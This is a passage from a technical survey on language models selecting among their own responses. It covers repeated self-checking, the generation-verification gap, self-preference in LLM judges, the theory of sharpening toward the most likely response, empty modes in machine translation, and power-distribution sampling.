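The main result from Kadavath and colleagues is that responses with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than responses in general, and the difference grew with model size. But they compared responses across whole benchmarks, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving out hard questions. This limits what the result shows about selection, because skipping hard questions helps a system that can decline to answer but not one that has to answer every question.

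### Checking each candidate many times

A single verdict is noisy, so one remedy is to ask the model again. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, did this on a large scale with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

1. Draw 200 responses to the question at a temperature of 1.5.
2. Check each response 50 times. In each check, the model rewrites the response as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and decides whether the final answer is right. The response's score is the share of checks that accept it.
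3. Return the response with the highest score. If the top three are within five percentage points and disagree on the answer, compare them in pairs, 100 times per pair. In each comparison the model finds where the two responses diverge and decides which is right at that point. The response that wins the most pairings is returned.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. The last column is coverage, the most that any selection rule could have achieved with the same 200 responses.

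| Benchmark (questions) | One response | Vote of 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparisons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |

Each result comes from a single run, and the advantage over voting on AIME is four questions. But the full procedure beat the vote on all four benchmarks, and a larger vote would not have matched it. With 1,000 responses, voting solved three AIME questions and 73 of the LiveBench reasoning questions, slightly fewer than with 200. On MATH, the checks alone did worse than the vote. The best candidates there had average scores of nearly 90%, so the direct comparisons were needed to separate them.

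On one AIME problem, checking identified the correct answer when majority voting could not. Of the 200 responses, 124 gave the wrong answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. That response passed 98% of its checks. Responses that answered 1 passed at most 36%, and the highest pass rate for any wrong answer was 76%, for the answer 6.

Zhao and colleagues found that, among questions with at least one right response, accuracy rose as the number of responses grew, even though each additional wrong response is another that the judge could mistake for a right one. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right response that is also well written, and therefore easier to verify.

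On AIME, the procedure costs about $650 per question at the prices of the time, because it runs 10,000 checks of about 13,000 tokens each, or 130 million tokens in total. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks would lower this to about $200. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks would lower it to $12, but a different model would then be grading the answers.

Repeated checks average out random variation in the judge's verdicts but don't correct its consistent mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts a right response 80% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If the response with more acceptances wins and ties are broken at random, the right one wins 70% of the time after one check each and 97% after ten. But if the judge accepts the wrong response 90% of the time, the right one wins 45% of the time after one check each and 27% after ten. Nie and colleagues observed a limit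 of this kind when they sampled up to 64 verdicts per solution. With a fixed cap on how many valid solutions the judge could reject, the share of invalid solutions it caught rose with the first additional verdicts and then levelled off.

### The generation-verification gap

Self-grading rests on the idea that a model can judge responses better than it can write them. Song and colleagues turn this into a quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let $f$ be the model that writes the responses, $g$ the model that judges them, and $J$ the average accuracy. Then

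$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w_g]\big) - J(f)$$

where $f[w_g]$ is the distribution of $f$'s responses after reweighting by $g$'s scores, for instance by discarding every response that $g$ rejects. When the same model does both jobs, the gap is the gain from self-grading. In the example with 40% right responses, it is 17 points for the good judge and −8 for the bad one.

A model that is right 99% of the time can gain only one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement. For the good judge, the relative gap is 17 points out of 60, or 29%.

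They measured both gaps in several families of models trained only to continue text, with 128 responses per prompt and one assessment of each response. On two mathematics benchmarks, they report that the smallest models gained nothing with almost any method of grading, though one of their tables shows a Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion parameters gaining 3.4 points when it used the probability of the word "Correct" as its score. Larger models did gain, and when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

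The gap grew when a stronger judge graded the same writer, and it shrank when the same judge graded a stronger writer, because the stronger writer's remaining errors were harder to detect. The gap could therefore grow or shrink as a model improves at both writing and judging.

The task matters at least as much as model size. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on four-by-four sudoku puzzles. For Natural Questions, the gap is measured after keeping the highest-scoring responses.

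| Model size | Factual questions: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 points | 2.1% | −0.07 points |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 points | 8.8% | 16.99 points |

Song and colleagues argue that a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to recall it, so grading its own factual answers adds almost nothing. A finished sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, and the largest model nearly tripled its sudoku accuracy by grading its own answers. The smaller models gained nothing even though the prompt included the rules for checking, which shows that a task can be easy to verify in theory and still be too hard for a given model to verify.

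The form of the question also affects the result. Filtering by the probability of "Correct" lowered accuracy or left it unchanged for some mid-sized models, while judgements with written reasoning always helped models of medium size and above. Different methods often gave different judgements, so combining them was useful. For the 72B model, filtering with any one of three methods gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points, and keeping only the responses that passed all three gained 3.65.

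### Early negative results

Some of the best-known evidence against self-grading predates these measurements. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and then answer again. (This is a different group from Huang, Block and colleagues, who developed the theory of self-improvement.) After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2-70B's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

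Earlier studies reported large gains from the same kind of prompting, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the key prevented the model from changing answers that were already right.

This experiment tests revision, which is harder than selection in that it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model that is right 95.5% of the time can gain at most 4.5 points by correcting its errors, but it would lose more than that by spoiling 5% of its right answers. Selection leaves every response unchanged, so a right answer remains available even if the judge wrongly rejects it once.

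*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing selection. It had models pick the best of their own answers from a list and compared the result with a random choice from the same list. In 54 of 56 experiments, the models' picks were not a statistically significant improvement. On trivia questions, Llama-2-7B scored 37.1% with random choice and 20.2% with its own picks.

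However, the lack of a significant improvement does not mean there was no improvement. Llama-2-70B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K, but this was not statistically significant with 1,319 questions. The strongest models had small gains on almost every task, and GPT-4-turbo already answered 93.6% of GSM8K questions correctly, so it had little room to improve there. Each model also chose among its answers in a single pass. The results show that the models of the time gained little from choosing quickly among their own answers, which is compatible with the larger gains that Zhao and colleagues later obtained from thousands of careful checks.

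Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, tried to improve votes by gpt-4o-mini, also an older model, on hard mathematics problems by replacing one of seven votes with another signal. When given a careful checking prompt, the same model was right 63.5% of the time, about the same as a single answer, and using this signal gave no reliable gain on closely split questions. An extra sample from the same model was right 65% of the time overall but only 44% on those questions. Much of that drop is to be expected, since the seven votes on such questions are right only about half the time. A stronger model from another company stayed at 86% on them.

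### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models are better at finding errors. Zhao and colleagues built a test from difficult cases left over from their search. Each case pairs a right and a wrong response by Gemini 1.5 Pro to the same question. The table shows how often other models accepted each kind of response, and how often they identified the right one when they saw both. The last column gives the result of the acceptance formula for a pool in which 40% of responses are right.

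| Judge | Accepts right | Accepts wrong | Identifies right one of two | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 69.0% | 43.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 77.5% | 56.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 55.5% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 75.4% | 43.5% | 80.0% | 53.6% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 100% | 31.2% | 84.5% | 68.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the reasoning version was much better at choosing between two responses. These cases are unusually hard, so all the judges would probably do better on ordinary questions. The judges were also grading another model's work rather than their own.

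Newer reasoning models still miss many errors in difficult proofs. Nie and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini because both models had difficulty with the problems. They set each judge's threshold so that it rejected no more than 5% of valid solutions. On a set of competition problems, repeated verdicts by gpt-oss-120b then caught only 38% of the invalid solutions. Using these verdicts to filter a pool in which 40% of responses are right would raise accuracy to just 51%.

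Asking more specific questions worked better than asking the same one again. Nie and colleagues had the model search each part of a solution for possible errors, then decide in separate requests whether each suspected error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. With the same limit on how many valid solutions could be rejected, gpt-oss-120b caught 70% of the invalid ones, and gpt-5-mini's rate rose from 58% to 83%. The method applies to solutions from any source, so these figures measure how well the models judge solutions in general, not their own in particular.

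A model that judges better does not necessarily gain more from grading its own answers. A reasoning model can already check its work while it writes, so its own checks may have missed the errors that remain in its finished responses. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that a given judge has less to catch when a stronger model writes the answers.

### Self-preference

A model's grades may be unreliable if it favors its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own texts above texts by people or other models when human readers considered the two equally good. All three models in the study could also identify their own text more than half the time. When further training made a model better or worse at recognizing its own text, its preference for that text rose or fell in proportion.

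A strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) controlled for quality by using mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. They had 11 models compare their own responses with those of seven others, in both orders, and looked at cases where exactly one of the two was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH-500, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

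Even that may not be favouritism, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, no matter which model wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, the judge's apparent preference for itself shrank by about 90%.

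Judges differed widely around this average. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers on MATH-500 a 33% chance of winning, slightly less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance, 20 points more than it gave other models', although this comparison covers only 20 questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues report that long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. Using their stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and strengthened the preference in Qwen models.

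For choosing among a model's own responses, much of this bias may not matter. Suppose the judge adds the same bonus $c$ to the grade of anything the model wrote, so that response $i$ with quality $q_i$ gets a score of

$$s_i = q_i + c$$

Every candidate gets the bonus, so the ranking stays the same. The bonus would matter if some candidates came from other models, or if the user kept every response above a fixed grade. It can also cause ties at the top of a scale. With a three-point bonus and a maximum grade of 10, responses that deserve 7 and 9 both receive 10. Song and colleagues observed high grades, but these still contained some useful information, since the larger models gained from filtering by score.

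A bonus that varies between candidates is more harmful than a uniform one. If a judge favours text it recognises as its own, it may give the largest bonus to the responses most typical of the model, whether or not they are right. Even a judge with no preference for its own writing will probably miss a mistake in its own candidates if it cannot detect the same mistake in another model's answer.

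## Sharpening: what selecting by a self-score aims at

Counting votes, averaging token probabilities and asking for a grade all favour the responses that score highest, which makes them forms of sharpening in the sense of Huang and colleagues. A fully sharpened model always returns a response with the highest self-reward:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y} \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}})$$

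Most of the theory addresses the mathematical question of whether a procedure reaches the response with the highest self-reward. How good that response is depends on the model, the task and the choice of self-reward. Huang and colleagues use a separate term, the "sharpening mechanism", for cases where the responses with the highest self-reward also perform best, but their theorems don't prove that this happens.

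### Different self-rewards, different targets

The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. Majority voting instead uses the total probability of the response's answer, $P(\text{answer}(y) \mid x)$. Self-certainty and the model's own grades are also self-rewards.

In the invented arithmetic problem, where 18 is the right answer, log-probability and voting favour different responses.

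| Response | Probability | Log-probability | Voting self-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight that reach 18 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.40 |
| The terse one that reaches 20 | 0.15 | −1.90 | 0.30 |
| Each of the three others that reach 20 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.30 |
| Each of the thirty other wrong ones | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 |

Sharpening by log-probability leads to the terse wrong response. Sharpening by votes leads to the eight right responses, which tie for first place.

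Dividing the log-probability by length changes the target to one that depends on response length. If the terse response has 10 tokens and the right ones have 100 each, their averages are −0.19 and −0.03 per token, so the right ones score higher. But a stray wrong response of 200 tokens would average −0.023 and score highest of all.

### Why scoring a response is easier than finding the best one

The model's weights already determine which response has the highest log-probability, so sharpening adds no information, only the computation needed to find that response. Finding it is provably NP-hard, so it can take a great deal of computation.

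Huang and colleagues construct a model with only two possible tokens. Each early token is a coin flip that assigns one point of a network to one of two groups. The next token is more likely to be one of the two, call it "yes", when more of the network's links run between the groups. A last token then lowers the probability of every response without a "yes". The most likely response therefore divides the network so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding such a division is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, even though sampling a response from this model or computing the probability of a given one is fast.

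The construction is a worst case. If the most likely response has a reasonably high probability, repeated sampling will find it without a clever search algorithm.

### When a model counts as sharpened

The formal results all use log-probability as the self-reward. Let $y^\star(x)$ be the base model's most likely response to prompt $x$, or the set of such responses if there is a tie, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the prompts come. A model $\hat{\pi}$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if

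$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\hat{\pi}(y^\star(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the model must assign at least 90% probability to the base model's most likely response on at least 95% of prompts, whether or not that response is correct.

In practice, raising the probability of the most likely response just above one half is enough, because greedy decoding will then find that response. If the product of its token probabilities is above one half, each of them must be above one half too, so at each step the response's next token is more probable than all the alternatives together. In the arithmetic problem, the probability of the terse response would have to rise from 0.15 to just over 0.5.

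### How many samples it takes

Best-of-N with log-probability as the score returns the most likely response whenever that response is among the $N$ draws. If its probability is $p$, all the draws miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$. To keep the chance of failure below $\rho$, it is therefore enough to draw

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{p}$$

responses. For $p = 0.15$ and a 5% chance of failure, that is 20 draws.

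The quantity $1/p$ is also the average number of draws before the most likely response first appears. Averaging it over prompts gives the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

A few difficult prompts can dominate this average. Suppose the most likely response has probability 0.5 on nine prompts and 0.001 on a tenth. The coefficient is then about 102, although nine of the ten prompts need only two draws on average.

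The coverage coefficient depends on the model's most likely response, whether or not that response is correct. It is therefore different from coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one sample is correct. A high coefficient is also undesirable, unlike high coverage, because it means that sharpening needs many samples.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the coefficient may be small on ordinary language tasks, and they cite studies that found high coverage. This is weak support, because coverage can be high when many different responses are right, even if each one is extremely improbable. A 300-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. If it were the most likely response, finding it would take about 50 trillion draws on average.

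They also analyse an easier target, which accepts any response nearly as probable as the best one. In the arithmetic problem, twelve responses are at least 0.3 times as probable as the terse one. Their total probability is 0.70, so five draws are enough to find one of them with 95% probability. But eight of the twelve are right and four are wrong, so a response that meets this target can still be wrong.

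The main lower bound concerns a harder task, which is to produce a model that is sharpened across the whole range of prompts. It covers any method that draws a fixed number of responses per prompt and reads their probabilities. For some sets $\Pi$ of possible base models, whose coverage coefficients are at most about $C$, the total number of responses $m$ must satisfy

$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,\big(1 + \log(C/\epsilon)\big)}$$

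Here $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which the most likely response may get half the probability or less, and $\gtrsim$ means the bound holds up to a constant factor. If we ignore the logarithm in the denominator, which changes slowly, doubling the coefficient doubles the number of samples required, and halving $\epsilon$ quadruples it.

One factor of $1/\epsilon$ comes from the difficult prompts. If $1/p$ averages $C$ across prompts, it could be as high as $C/\epsilon$ on a share $\epsilon$ of them, so a fixed number of draws per prompt has to be about $C/\epsilon$. The other factor comes from the number of prompts needed to learn behaviour that fails on at most a share $\epsilon$ of new prompts.

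Choosing the number of draws separately for each prompt removes one of these factors. Huang and colleagues give a rule that stops after $k$ draws once

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_{\max}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely response seen so far. With $\delta = 0.1$, a prompt whose best response has a probability of 0.9 needs only four draws. One whose best response so far has a probability of 0.15 needs 20. The rule works because a more probable response, if there were one, would very likely have appeared by then.

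### When sharpening succeeds and the answer is wrong

In the arithmetic problem, best-of-N by log-probability returns the terse wrong response whenever it is drawn, which happens with probability $1 - 0.85^N$. When it isn't drawn, the eleven responses with a probability of 0.05 each have the next-highest score, and eight of them are right. The table's figures are based on breaking ties at random.

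| Draws | Returns the terse response | Returns a right response | At least one draw is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 28% | 46% | 64% |
| 5 | 56% | 32% | 92% |
| 20 | 96% | 3% | over 99.9% |

With two draws, accuracy improves, because the more probable of two responses is less likely to be one of the thirty stray errors. With more draws, the procedure selects the terse response increasingly often. By 20 draws, it has almost certainly found the most likely response, as the theory predicts, and the answer it returns is almost always wrong. A majority vote over five draws would return the answer 18 in 57% of cases.

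A rise in accuracy at small $N$ does not show that the most likely response is right, because the rise may come only from removing unlikely errors. Someone who tested only one and two draws would see such a rise and conclude that the method works.

### What happened in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on seven models: four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. All are small or old by 2026 standards. The six tasks were GSM8K, MATH problems with numerical answers, true-or-false logic questions from ProntoQA, and college biology, physics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used the first 256 questions of each task, although the reported accuracies imply that the three college sets had only 100 to 144. They drew 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 512 tokens each, and subsampled these to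 simulate smaller values of $N$.

With log-probability as the score, best-of-N beat a single random draw for every model on every task. This is evidence that likelihood contains information about correctness, since the comparison is between responses to the same question. But greedy decoding is harder to beat and requires only one response. Best-of-50 did worse than greedy decoding in 18 of the 42 combinations of model and task. The median relative gain was about 2%, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to 51%.

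Other self-rewards did better. The length-normalised score had a median gain of about 3% and fell below greedy decoding in 10 combinations. Majority voting had a median gain of about 11%, fell below greedy decoding in only 2 combinations, and beat plain log-probability in 36. The table converts the relative gains into accuracies for some of the more instructive cases.

| Model and task | Greedy | Log-probability | Length-normalised | Majority vote | At least one of 50 right |
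|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, MATH | 67.6% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 80.7% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 23.0% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 39.6% | 81.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, GSM8K | 70.3% | 62.0% | 71.1% | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, biology | 61.8% | 52.6% | 54.0% | 68.9% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, physics | 14.7% | 33.3% | 26.4% | 29.3% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3 Small, ProntoQA | 59.4% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 50.8% | 90.3% |

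The largest relative gain for log-probability, 127%, is in the physics row. Greedy decoding got only 14.7% of the physics questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so much of the gain probably comes from a fault in the baseline. The high coverage on the college questions and ProntoQA also means little, because 50 random guesses among two or four options would nearly always include the right one.

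Accuracy usually stopped improving after 10 to 20 draws, and in some cases it declined. Huang and colleagues give two causes. One is that when a model is weak at a task, its probabilities are a poor guide to which response is right, as with Llama-3.2-3B. The other is that log-probability favours short responses, which leave out the reasoning that helps a model reach the right answer. They observed this with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, and the table supports their explanation, since dividing log-probability by length turned a loss of about eight points into a small gain. This did little for Llama-3.2-3B on biology, where majority voting still beat greedy decoding by seven points.

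Huang and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of right and wrong responses in four combinations of model and task. Right responses tended to have higher values, though the difference was less clear on ProntoQA. But these comparisons pool responses to many questions, so some of the difference could reflect how hard the questions were, as with other confidence scores.

### The most likely response can be empty

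Best-of-50 rarely finds the most likely response when that response has a tiny probability. Machine translation allows a more direct test, because researchers in that field have found the model's most probable output exactly. Translation models also generate text one token at a time, and their users long assumed that the most probable output was the best one.

Every token added to a text lowers its probability, so once a search has found one complete translation, it can discard any partial translation that is already less probable. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this to make exact search feasible for 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. The table compares exact search with greedy decoding and with beam search, which here keeps ten promising partial translations at each step. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a human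 translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | BLEU | Missed the most likely translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the token that marks the end. The ordinary search methods worked well because they failed to find this empty translation. A larger and more carefully tuned model still gave it the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences.

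For example, suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the text immediately. A good 30-token translation with a probability of 0.75 per token has a total probability of about 0.00018, so the empty translation is more than five times as likely. Unlike the empty translation, a good one can be worded in thousands of ways, and the probability is split among them. The terse wrong response in the arithmetic problem scores higher for the same reason.

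Length normalisation removes most of the damage. On about half of the test sentences, exact search scored 27.2 BLEU without it and 36.4 with it, compared with 37.0 for plain beam search. When Stahlberg and Byrne forced exact search to match the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9. Log-probability was therefore a useful guide among translations of the right length, though a user would not know that length in advance.

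Even at a fixed length, higher probability may help only up to a point. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) cites an experiment on open-ended text in which human ratings first rose with likelihood and then fell.

### Is the model at fault, or the target?

Eikema and Aziz argue that the empty translations result from choosing the single most likely output, known as the mode, rather than from a bad model. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates their point. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet almost every actual sequence contains about 40 tails. Even a perfect model of the coin would therefore give a misleading picture of it if judged only by its most likely sequence.

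Eikema and Aziz tested this by drawing random translations from models that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. The samples resembled human translations in length and, reasonably well, in word use. Beam search outputs were usually shorter and less like the training text. Even after 1,000 draws per sentence, the distinct translations covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair, and less on text from other domains. They conclude that the mode, the single most probable translation, holds so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary.

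However, a good response can have a low probability. If an answer has a million equally good phrasings, each one is very improbable. Choosing the mode becomes harmful when a bad response is concentrated in one form and the good ones are spread over many. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is a poor choice for translation, but investigates what causes bad modes and whether methods that search for likely outputs can still be useful.

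The case against the mode therefore applies only to sharpening that uses likelihood as the self-reward. In a vote, a bad response doesn't win just by being more likely than each good one, because responses with the same answer are counted together. Under minimum Bayes risk decoding, an empty translation gets a low score because it resembles almost none of the other samples. Eikema and Aziz found that an approximate version of this method gave competitive translations, especially when the model was uncertain. But these self-rewards can also be highest for a bad response, as happens in voting whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong.

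Using a small number of draws also helps when the most likely response is a bad one. If that response is empty and has a probability of one in a thousand, 50 draws will include it only about 5% of the time, but 5,000 draws will include it more than 99% of the time. The best-of-50 experiments of Huang and colleagues therefore measure only the benefit of moving part of the way toward the most likely response, which is the target of their theory. The plateau after 10 to 20 draws does not prove that the search had found that response, since a response with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear in 20 or even 50 draws. A more powerful search could therefore make the answers worse, as exact search did in translation.

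## Sampling directly from a sharpened distribution

Best-of-N draws complete responses and then chooses among them. Another approach changes the distribution the responses come from, so that a single draw is more likely to be good. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed the power distribution for this purpose. It raises the base model's probability for each whole response to a power $\alpha$ above one, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

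$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the base model. As $\alpha$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the most likely response, the target of sharpening by log-probability. Most experiments use $\alpha = 4$, so if one response is twice as probable as another under the base model, it becomes sixteen times as probable.

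In the invented arithmetic problem, where 18 is the right answer, the power distribution changes the probabilities as follows.

| Power | 18 (right) | 20 (wrong) | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 43% | 14% |
| 2 | 38% | 57% | 6% |
| 4 | 9% | 91% | under 0.1% |

Mild sharpening helps a little because it removes stray errors. At higher powers, the probability of the terse wrong response rises, reaching 42% at power 2 and 88% at power 4. A perfect sampler at power 4 would be right far less often than the base model.

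### Why a low temperature gives a different result

Sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ also raises probabilities to the power $\alpha$, but it does so one token at a time and rescales them at every step. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a made-up model that works out 2 + 2. The model first either plans (probability 0.4) or guesses (probability 0.6). It then answers 4 with probability 0.95 if it planned and 0.55 if it guessed.

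| Response | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, then 5 | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Guess, then 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess, then 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |

The low temperature sharpens the first choice without accounting for what follows, so the model guesses 84% of the time. The power distribution favours planning, because "plan, then 4" is the most probable whole response. The probability of the right answer is 71% under the base model, 74% at the low temperature and 86% at power 4.

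Ji and colleagues prove that the two distributions differ by a single factor at each step. If $p(v)$ is the base model's probability for the next token $v$, the power distribution chooses $v$ with probability proportional to

$$p(v)^\alpha \, \zeta(v), \qquad \zeta(v) = \sum_{\text{completions } c} p(c \mid v)^\alpha$$

Low-temperature sampling leaves out the lookahead factor $\zeta(v)$, which is large when one completion has most of the probability and small when many completions share it. In the example, the factor is 0.81 after planning and 0.13 after guessing. Including it helps when careful reasoning leads to one likely conclusion, but hurts in the arithmetic problem, where eight different routes lead to the right answer. Computing the factor exactly requires summing over every possible completion, so practical methods have to approximate it.

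### Rewriting a response many times

Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose probabilities are known only up to a constant.

1. Generate the first 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, keep everything before it, and generate the rest again at the same temperature.
3. Replace the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability

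$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)^\alpha \; q(y \mid y')}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^\alpha \; q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

   and otherwise keep the old text. Here $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$.

4. After ten attempts, add another 192 tokens and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the longer text, until the response is finished or reaches 3,072 tokens.

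The sum over all responses cancels in the ratio, so the procedure needs only the probabilities of the two texts. With enough rewrites, the output follows the power distribution exactly, but the number needed may be enormous.

To see why, suppose each proposal in the arithmetic problem is an entirely new response from the base model. The ratio then simplifies to $(\pi_{\text{base}}(y')/\pi_{\text{base}}(y))^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 4$, a move from a right response (probability 0.05) to the terse wrong one (probability 0.15) has a ratio of $3^3 = 27$, so the procedure always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move on average only once in 27 attempts.

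Karan and Du compared their method with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers. For GRPO, they used models that they or others had trained on MATH problems. The table gives accuracy for some of the combinations they tested.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
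| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Reinforcement learning did better on mathematics with both Qwen models, while power sampling did better on programming, which the training had not covered. The 60-point difference in the last row is misleading because GRPO made that model worse than it was before training. Lowering the temperature alone produced most of power sampling's gain on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points, without extra computation.

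Power sampling kept the responses more varied than reinforcement learning did. On MATH-500, GRPO's coverage levelled off as the number of samples grew. Power sampling's coverage stayed above the base model's until the two met at the largest sample counts.

The method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. Running time increases by a larger factor because each rewrite has to finish before the next begins. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured running times between 10 and 43 times those of ordinary sampling.

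### Looking ahead and pruning in parallel

Ji and colleagues avoid rewriting by estimating the lookahead factor directly. At each step, their method considers eight candidates and has the base model continue each one eight times. These continuations are called rollouts. The estimate of $\zeta(v)$ is the average of $p(c \mid v)^{\alpha-1}$ over the rollouts. The exponent is $\alpha - 1$ rather than $\alpha$ because likelier completions already appear more often among the rollouts. A jackknife correction recomputes the result with each rollout left out in turn, which removes most of the bias from using so few rollouts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the method averaged 0.22 minutes per prompt with 75.8% accuracy, compared with 2.5 minutes and 74.8% for Metropolis-Hastings.

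Azizi and colleagues instead use sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial responses at once and repeatedly replaces the weak ones.

1. Start 64 responses with equal weights, and extend each by one token at a time, at a temperature of $1/\alpha$.
2. After each token, multiply the response's weight by $\sum_v p(v)^\alpha$, where $p$ is the base model's next-token distribution at that step, before the temperature changes it.
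3. Every 64 tokens, compute the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i W_i^2$, where $W_i$ is response $i$'s share of the total weight. This is 64 when the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight.
4. If it is below 32, resample: copy responses with high weights, drop those with low weights, and make the weights equal again.
5. At the end, choose one response at random in proportion to the weights.

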